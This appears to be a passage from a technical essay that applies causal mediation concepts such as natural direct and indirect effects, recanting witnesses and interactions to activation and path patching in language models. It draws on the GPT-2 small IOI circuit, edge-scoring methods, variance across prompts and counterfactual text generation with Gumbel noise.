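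Ordinary natural effects have this problem too if the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt return to the workshop for unemployed people, which may increase participants' self-confidence. This could help them find work and directly improve their mood. The natural direct effect keeps employment as it would be without the workshop, so self-confidence must take its no-workshop value when it affects employment and its workshop value when it affects mood. This effect can't be identified even under Pearl's assumption that background conditions are independent.

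Extra assumptions can help identify the effects, as *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) also notes. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, show that the effects are identifiable in a linear outcome model if the two mediators do not interact. Another option is to define different effects using a "recanting twin", which replaces one of the witness's two values with a random draw from its distribution, much as resample ablation does. We then no longer need data that link two values for the same person. In simulations by Le and colleagues, the resulting effects had the opposite sign to the natural ones in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 per cent.

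### Do recanting witnesses explain misleading patching scores?

The residual stream makes recanting witnesses unavoidable in a transformer. To measure the pure indirect effect through head 9.9, the stream entering layer 9 must take its value under x where the head reads it and its value under x* where it continues past the head. Measuring the effect through any other head or MLP requires the same split.

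We can nevertheless compute the effect in a neural network, because a program can send different values along different edges. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, distinguish three kinds of intervention. A node intervention gives a variable one value everywhere, an edge intervention can give it a different value on each outgoing edge, and a path intervention can give it a different value for each path. They show that the result of a path intervention is not identifiable under Pearl's assumptions if the intervention cannot be rewritten as an edge intervention. But they remark that it might be possible to construct the necessary joint outcomes for some units, such as logic gates in a digital circuit. A neural network is such a unit, since we can run the same prompt in both versions and store both values.

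Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the recanting witness as the structure underlying known failures of the natural indirect effect. They argue that, because the residual stream guarantees one for every mediator, there is reason to doubt that patching isolates a component's contribution. This runs together two separate problems. A recanting witness prevents us from *identifying* an effect from certain data. Interaction prevents separate effects from *adding up*, even when we know each of them exactly. Either can occur without the other:

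| Model | Recanting witness? | Sum of separate path effects | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = X, W = Z + X, Y = Z + W | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Z = X, W = Z + X, Y = Z + W + Z·W | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| B = X, M = 1 + 2X, Y = B + M | No | 3 | 3 |
| B = X, M = 1 + 2X, Y = B + M + B·M | No | 4 | 6 |

The last row is the earlier worked example, which has an interaction of 2 although no variable ever needs two values.

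The paper's results also suggest that interaction is the cause. Every head in GPT-2 small has a recanting witness, but INT is large for head 9.9 and almost zero for the circuit's heads in the last layer. INT also vanishes when the later layers are affine, even though the skip connection is still there. Interaction requires a bypass, but a bypass does not determine how large the interaction is.

### Path patching in four forward passes

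Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to find out which heads affect which others. It measures a sender head's effect along paths to one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or any one of the query, key and value inputs to a later head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to. A position's *value* is the information the head then copies from it.

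The procedure uses a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x*:

1. Run the model on x* and store the activations.
2. Run the model on x and store the activations.
3. Run the model on x again with the sender's output from x*. Freeze every other head at its output from step 2, but let the MLPs and the rescaling steps recompute. Record the input that each receiver would get.
4. Run the model on x once more, replacing only the receivers' inputs with the recorded ones. Everything after the receivers recomputes normally.

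The path's effect is how much the logit difference drops from the ordinary clean run to step 4, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. This is noising applied only to certain paths, and all other paths keep their clean values. To apply Pearl's definition directly, we would have to treat the clean prompt as the reference.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every path from sender to receiver that goes through another head. The MLPs are still recomputed, so paths through them remain open. In this method, a "direct" effect is therefore one that doesn't pass through other heads. For example, the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits covers eight paths, because the signal can pass through or skip each of the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11. If one of these MLPs responds to a combination of the head's output and the rest of the residual stream, the direct effect includes that interaction.

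Path patching can give very different results from patching the whole head. Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. Yet noising the whole head lowers the logit difference only slightly for 9.9 and raises it for 9.6. Much of this discrepancy probably arises because later heads can compensate when a whole head changes, but path patching freezes them.

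### How path patching traced the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. At each stage, they treated the heads they had just found as receivers and tested every earlier head as a sender. In the example sentence, "John" is the repeated name and "Mary" is the correct answer.

| Receiver | Senders found | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream at the last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers; patching lowers the logit difference |
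| Final stream at the last token | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers; patching raises it |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Duplicate token and induction heads |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads |
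| Keys of the induction heads, at the token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

After knocking out the name movers, they tested the paths to the logits again. They classed a head as a backup name mover if its direct effect then exceeded 2 per cent and it belonged to no other group.

At every stage, Wang and colleagues measured the change in the final logit difference, not the change in the receiver. A sender therefore counted only if it affected the answer, which matters because causal dependence is not transitive. They did not test every route. For example, they did not trace what affects the name movers' keys and values, because they expected to find little task-specific information there.

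Wang and colleagues present the effects of individual paths only as charts, but other tests support the roles in the table. To check that the name movers copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to one name. In more than 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. When they patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

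Wang and colleagues then asked what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid. It could be a particular name (a token signal) or the place where the repeated name first occurs (a position signal). They patched the heads' whole outputs from sentences that changed one signal or both, which gave these logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
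|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the logit for "John" higher than the logit for "Mary" on average, whereas inverting the token signal alone only halves the logit difference in favor of "Mary". The two effects are nearly additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, and inverting the token signal lowers it by about 2.

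The position signal seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching their outputs from sentences with a different position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

The traced circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra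 text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Consider two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Four paths run through them, and the output is

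f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. We can now change x₃, which passes through both layers, without changing the input to any other path.

This format can describe sets of paths that marked edges cannot. Suppose two edges lead into a variable and two lead out, which makes four paths. We want to select only the path that uses the first edge in and the first edge out, and the path that uses the second of each. To do this with marked edges, we have to mark all four, which also selects the other two paths. With a separate input for each path, we can select any combination.

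A researcher hypothesizes which paths matter, then gives those paths the reference prompt and all others a second prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average size of the change in output and divide it by the change that occurs when no path is treated as important. They subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained. In Pearl's terms, they measure the effect along the supposedly *unimportant* paths and expect it to be zero.

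They tested the standard account of induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can use the earlier name to predict "athan". In the minimal account, a previous token head in the first layer marks "athan" as having followed "N", and an induction head in the second layer finds that mark and copies "athan". They ran a model with two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs on 100,000 passages of web text. An account scores 0 per cent if it does no better than treating all paths through the two induction heads as unimportant.

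| Paths treated as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The minimal account | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to the token they are at | 48.6% |
| Also matches over the three most recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one induction head repeat earlier tokens in general | 73.5% |

They found the last group by looking at where the patched model did worse than the original. It often did worse on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport", even when the preceding words did not match. Thus one of the "induction heads" also raises the probability of earlier words regardless of context. More than a quarter of the effect is still unexplained, although the model is far smaller than GPT-2 small.

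The choice of the second prompt in path patching can also help narrow down what information a component uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on texts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, which the model usually continues with a larger number. Adding noise to the number for head 5.6 alone reduced the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0 per cent. They suggest that this head helps recognize that the token is a number, but not which number it is.

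A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient to explain the model's behaviour, but the model may use other paths too. If a network decides by majority vote among identical components, any majority of them explains its behaviour completely. Paths that cancel each other out also count as unimportant, even if each has a large effect alone. The method gives all unimportant paths the same second prompt, because two paths that cancel on one prompt may not cancel when each receives a different prompt.

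### Too many paths, and the order of switching

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the network's 12 layers. Distinguishing between token positions, or between a head's queries, keys and values, would increase the count further. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by testing large groups of paths together and reusing intermediate results that paths share.

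Even with few paths, dividing the total effect between them requires a choice. In the example with Z and W, let a, b and c be the separate inputs to X → Z → Y, X → W → Y and X → Z → W → Y. The output is then

Y = a + b + c + ab + ac

If we switch the paths from 0 to 1 one after another, the changes always add up to 5, but each path's share depends on when we switch it:

| Order | X → Z → Y | X → W → Y | X → Z → W → Y |
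|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The path switched first gets its pure effect, with all others still at x*. The path switched last gets its total effect, including every interaction with the others. Le and colleagues define their natural path-specific effects using one such order. Their model has four paths, so there are 24 possible orders, and the choice of order affects the shares whenever the paths interact. Averaging each path's share over all orders gives the Shapley values, which are 2, 1.5 and 1.5 in the example.

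### Scoring edges instead of paths

Most automated methods score edges, of which there are far fewer than paths. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that even components in non-adjacent layers have an edge between them, because all components share the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs.

Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another, and everything downstream responds, so the score combines the effects of all paths that use the edge. Studies also differ in which run they patch. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which investigates how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, defines an edge's effect as the change from inserting its clean value into a corrupted run. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as the change from replacing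 the edge's value with a reference value in an ordinary run. If the reference value comes from a corrupted run, this is noising, so the two definitions differ by an interaction, as they do for whole components.

Exact scores need a separate patched run for every edge and every pair of prompts, so *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) and *What Drives Representation Steering?* both use an approximation. The basic version, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of the outcome with respect to the receiver's input. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score all edges. A refinement, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts.

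We can compare these methods on the example with Z and W, taking the basic gradient at x*:

| Edge | Denoising | Noising | Gradient at x* | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| X → W | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z → W | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z → Y | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| W → Y | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The simple gradient matches denoising on every edge except X → Z. That edge feeds two interacting paths, and a slope measured at x* misses the interaction. The averaged gradient is halfway between noising and denoising on every edge, so it estimates neither the pure nor the total effect. It is exactly halfway because this example is quadratic, but averaging in a real network also uses gradients from states where the rest of the network has partly changed.

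ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a search method from 2023, patches edges directly, without a linear approximation, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes. It starts at the output and works backwards, removing every edge whose patch changes the outcome by less than a chosen threshold. Removed edges stay patched while the search continues, so the result can depend on the order in which edges are tested. If either of two edges is enough to maintain the behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. *APP* (2025) reduces the computation needed for path patching by first pruning the model for the task, which leaves fewer heads to test.

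An edge score cannot show which path through the edge matters. In the example, the denoising score of 2 for W → Y combines the effects of X → W → Y and X → Z → W → Y, and it would also be 2 if one of those paths carried the whole effect. A researcher has to patch the individual paths to separate their effects.

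## Single prompts, averages over prompts and sampled outputs

Patching gives a separate effect for every pair of prompts, but most published scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of pairs. Interpretability researchers can look at the individual effects before averaging them, whereas epidemiologists can only compare groups.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, like that of a head that does nothing. A trial of a drug that helps half of its patients and harms the rest equally would also find no average effect, and the trial data might never reveal the two groups. In a network, we can find the two groups just by listing the effect on each prompt.

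Interactions can cancel in the same way. If INT is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average pure direct and indirect effects add up to the average total effect, even though they don't on any single prompt.

An average also doesn't show whether components contribute on the same prompts. Suppose heads A and B each have an average effect of 1. Both might contribute 1 on every prompt, or A might contribute 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while B does the reverse. In the second case, a circuit diagram that shows A and B side by side describes a computation that doesn't occur on any prompt.

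### Shares of an effect

When effects are measured as differences, we get the same result whether we subtract or average first. For ratios, the order matters. Suppose the indirect effect is 1 on each of two prompts, and the total effects are 1 and 10. The mediated shares (indirect effect divided by total effect) are 1 and 0.1, so their mean is 0.55. If we average the effects before dividing, the share is 1 / 5.5 ≈ 0.18.

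This second figure is an average of the same two shares, weighted by each prompt's total effect: (1/11) × 1 + (10/11) × 0.1 = 0.18. The mean share describes an average prompt, while the ratio of means describes the effect summed over the whole dataset. Researchers who report a mediated fraction should state which of the two they computed.

Shares for single prompts also become erratic when the total effect is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) divides the effect that a circuit reproduces by the total effect and measures how far the result is from 1. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, this error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more edges. The worst errors mostly came from prompts with tiny total effects. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on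 prompts with large total effects, so an error of 80 reflects a small denominator more than a bad circuit.

Proportional effects have a similar problem. Suppose the outcome rises from 0.01 to 5 on one prompt and from 0.5 to 5 on another. The proportional effects are 499 and 9, with a mean of 254, but the average outcome rises from 0.255 to 5, a proportional effect of 18.6. Vig and colleagues average the proportional effects of single prompts, so a few prompts with very low starting values may account for much of their average of 112 in GPT-2 small.

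### Which prompts the average describes

For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report separate average effects of 129 for female stereotypes and 15 for male ones. Their list has 122 male and 26 female professions, excluding words that are gendered by definition. Weighting the two averages by these counts gives about 35, but the published overall average is 112. Swapping the labels gives 109, and the same swap gives a result within 3 per cent of the published overall average in all five trained GPT-2 models. The labels in the table are therefore probably reversed, which would mean that male stereotypes have the larger effects. Either way, a list with equal numbers of male and female professions would have an average of about 72 in GPT-2 small.

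Researchers sometimes choose prompts by the size of the effect they are measuring. For the Winobias sentences, Vig and colleagues dropped every prompt with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249, so the 73 dropped prompts must have averaged about −0.04.

The filtered results cover only sentences on which the model shows the stereotype fairly clearly, so they are weak evidence about pronoun sentences in general. The filter also keeps different prompts for different models, 61 for DistilGPT-2 and 101 for GPT-2 XL, so any comparison between models also compares different sets of sentences. The main trend still appears without the filter, as the unfiltered average also rises, from 0.012 in DistilGPT-2 to 0.660 in GPT-2 XL.

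Filtering can also distort the split between direct and indirect effects. If a prompt has a pure direct effect of +2, a pure indirect effect of −2 and no interaction, its total effect is zero, so the filter drops it even though the mediator matters a great deal there. The two effects therefore oppose each other less often in the remaining prompts than in the full set.

### How widely effects vary

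Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across their 1,000 IOI pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. Judging by their confidence intervals, the four exceptions are name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the two negative name movers.

Backup head 10.6, for example, has a mean effect of +0.309 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. If its effects were normally distributed, it would lower the logit difference on roughly a third of prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is only ±0.04 because the study used so many pairs, but that precision is of little help in predicting the head's effect on a single prompt.

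Total indirect effects seem steadier, at least for some important heads. For heads 3.0, 5.5 and 7.9, the standard deviation is about half the mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found much the same for the edges of GPT-2 small when they noised each edge separately on every prompt. Edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects with gradients, gave standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation in published edge scores therefore comes from the approximation rather than the network.

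### From the tested prompts to new ones

Patching gives the exact effect for the prompts a researcher runs, but a claim about "the IOI task" also covers prompts nobody ran, so it needs statistics. If the prompts are independent draws, the standard error of the average effect is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. When the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the mean to within about 10 per cent.

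Choosing a circuit is harder, because a tiny change in an edge's score can move it across the cut-off for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across three tasks and three models was 0.561, which is equivalent to two 100-edge circuits sharing about 72 edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

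Resampling prompts from the same generator gave a circuit overlap of 0.790, and paraphrasing them gave 0.799. It is odd that paraphrasing changed the circuits less, but the two figures are not quite comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

A better scoring method reduces this instability. EAP-IG weights the gradient equally at every step between the two prompts, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight it by how far the edge's activation moves during that step. With their weighting, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

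Larger samples do not help with another problem, which is that prompts built from templates are not independent draws. Suppose n prompts are spread evenly over k templates, effects vary between templates with variance τ², and they vary within a template with variance σ². Then

variance of the average = τ²/k + σ²/n

With τ = σ = 1, 15 templates and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.26. Treating the prompts as independent gives 0.045, which is almost six times too small. Adding more names and places to the same templates reduces only the second term. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat their 1,000 pairs as independent, so their confidence intervals reflect the variation expected from new names in the same templates, but not from new wordings.

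### One circuit or several

Several recent studies suggest that differences between templates are large. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group but almost none across groups. In one test, they tried to make plural verbs more likely by patching a prompt using another prompt's circuit, but this made singular verbs more likely instead.

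*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that make each head attend where it does, without patching, across two name orders and 15 wordings of the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, while in Pythia-160M they formed many smaller clusters according to the wording. Head 9.9 is in both GPT-2 clusters but receives different signals in each. For example, when the correct name comes second, several earlier heads seem to mark it as the second item of a pair.

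Averaging can merge such mechanisms without any warning. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured what share of the model's behaviour it reproduced:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Share reproduced on addition | Share reproduced on boxes |
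|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well as the specialised ones, so a high score is no evidence that the prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues then made variants of single tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. They recommend grouping prompts with similar scores before averaging, and treating each group as a hypothesis about a separate mechanism.

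How much circuits differ between prompts also depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models, and collected the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. This common set made up a median of 88.6 per cent of a single prompt's circuit when the components were heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. The large overlap in heads and MLPs does not show that they form a mechanism specific to the task, because ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by nearly as much as ablating the task's own.

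### The paired prompt is the treatment

For a given clean prompt, a head's indirect effect depends on the corrupted prompt. The effect is defined for the change from x* to x, so choosing the corrupted prompt means choosing the treatment. Similarly, a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo measures a different effect from one that compares it with an older drug.

The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112 when Vig and colleagues changed professions to "man" or "woman", but 7.5 when they changed them to "person" and measured the probability of "they". The outcome changed along with the treatment, so the replacement word alone does not explain the gap. The average of 112 also mixes two treatments, because "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

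When a study draws corrupted prompts at random, it averages effects over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Méloux and colleagues write the target as the expected effect over the joint distribution of the two. Effects then vary between clean prompts and also between corrupted partners of the same clean prompt. Giving each clean prompt several partners would separate these two sources of variation. In the IOI data of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, each clean prompt has one partner with new random names, so we can't tell how much of the variation in head 10.6's effect comes from the choice of partner.

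The effect of Gaussian noise depends on its amplitude. Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found different circuits at different amplitudes. The overlap between circuits was least predictable at around 0.2.

### When the output is sampled text

So far the outcome has been a number computed from the logits, which gives each prompt exactly one outcome. But users see sampled text, and the same prompt can produce a refusal in one sample and an answer in another. When the outcome depends on the sampled text, the unit must include both the prompt and the random draw, with the draw treated as a background condition u.

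A researcher who only wants to know how often a model refuses can average over sampled outputs. This gives each prompt a refusal rate, and the definitions of the four runs and all the effects stay the same. It is harder to find out what the model *would have written* in a particular conversation if a head had behaved differently, because we have to hold the sampling randomness fixed, and what that means is not defined for ordinary samplers.

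*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) propose the same solution. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number v between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log v). It adds g to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its usual probability, but all the randomness now comes from the noise. Rerunning the model with the same noise but a different prompt or a patched head therefore gives a definite counterfactual text.

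The answer depends on the choice of sampler. Suppose the next token can be A, B or C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the reference prompt | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability on the changed prompt | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Another sampler might lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token where a single random number falls. The number 0.6 gives B on the reference prompt and C on the changed one. With Gumbel noise, a draw that gave B on the reference prompt always gives B on the changed one, because B's probability has risen relative to A's and stayed the same relative to C's. Changing the prompt changes the token on 45 per cent of draws with the line sampler and on 30 per cent with Gumbel noise. Both samplers produce the same probabilities on both prompts, so no amount of sampled text could show which figure is right. Cross-world independence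 raised the same difficulty in human studies.

Ravfogel and colleagues justify Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, as a version of a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Chatzi and colleagues justify it by its stability, meaning that the sampled token changes only if another token has become more likely relative to it. They note that this guarantee can fail when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as many samplers do.

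The choice is less arbitrary for researchers who run the model themselves. They can build the sampler with Gumbel noise, and the counterfactual is then a fact about that sampler. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step so they can recreate the noise. When that state wasn't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise at random from the values that would have produced the observed text. They tested interventions on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B this way and found that edits aimed at one trait, such as gender, also changed unrelated parts of the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

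*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always raises the probability of the observed token. In the example, a draw that gave B on the original prompt always gives B again on the changed prompt, whereas a fresh draw would give B 45 per cent of the time. So when a counterfactual text closely resembles the original, part of the resemblance comes from the sampler.

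### Generated text as a mediator

Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next step, so it mediates the effects of everything before it. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and keep the sampling noise the same, the sentence continues with lavender instead of the sea.

A longer stretch of text can also serve as the mediator, such as the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Suppose we measure how often a model refuses a request, with these invented figures:

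| | Reasoning written for x* | Reasoning written for x |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt x\*** | 10% | 60% |
| **Prompt x** | 30% | 90% |

The total effect is 80 percentage points, the pure direct effect is 20, and the pure indirect effect is 50, which leaves an interaction of 10. Most of the change in refusals passes through the written reasoning.

These averages do not depend on the sampling scheme, provided the sampler draws new noise for each token. The noise used to sample the reasoning is then independent of the noise used to sample the answer, so the mediation formula holds by construction for a fixed pair of prompts. Someone without access to the model's activations can also estimate these averages if the model's provider lets users supply the start of a response.

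If a head is patched only while the model reads the prompt, the patch can still affect later tokens through two mediators, the text generated so far and the altered activations at the prompt's positions, which later tokens attend to. Forcing the model to repeat the original words blocks the effect through the text but not the effect through attention. A study of sampled text therefore has to state at which steps it applies the patch and whether the model may then generate different text.
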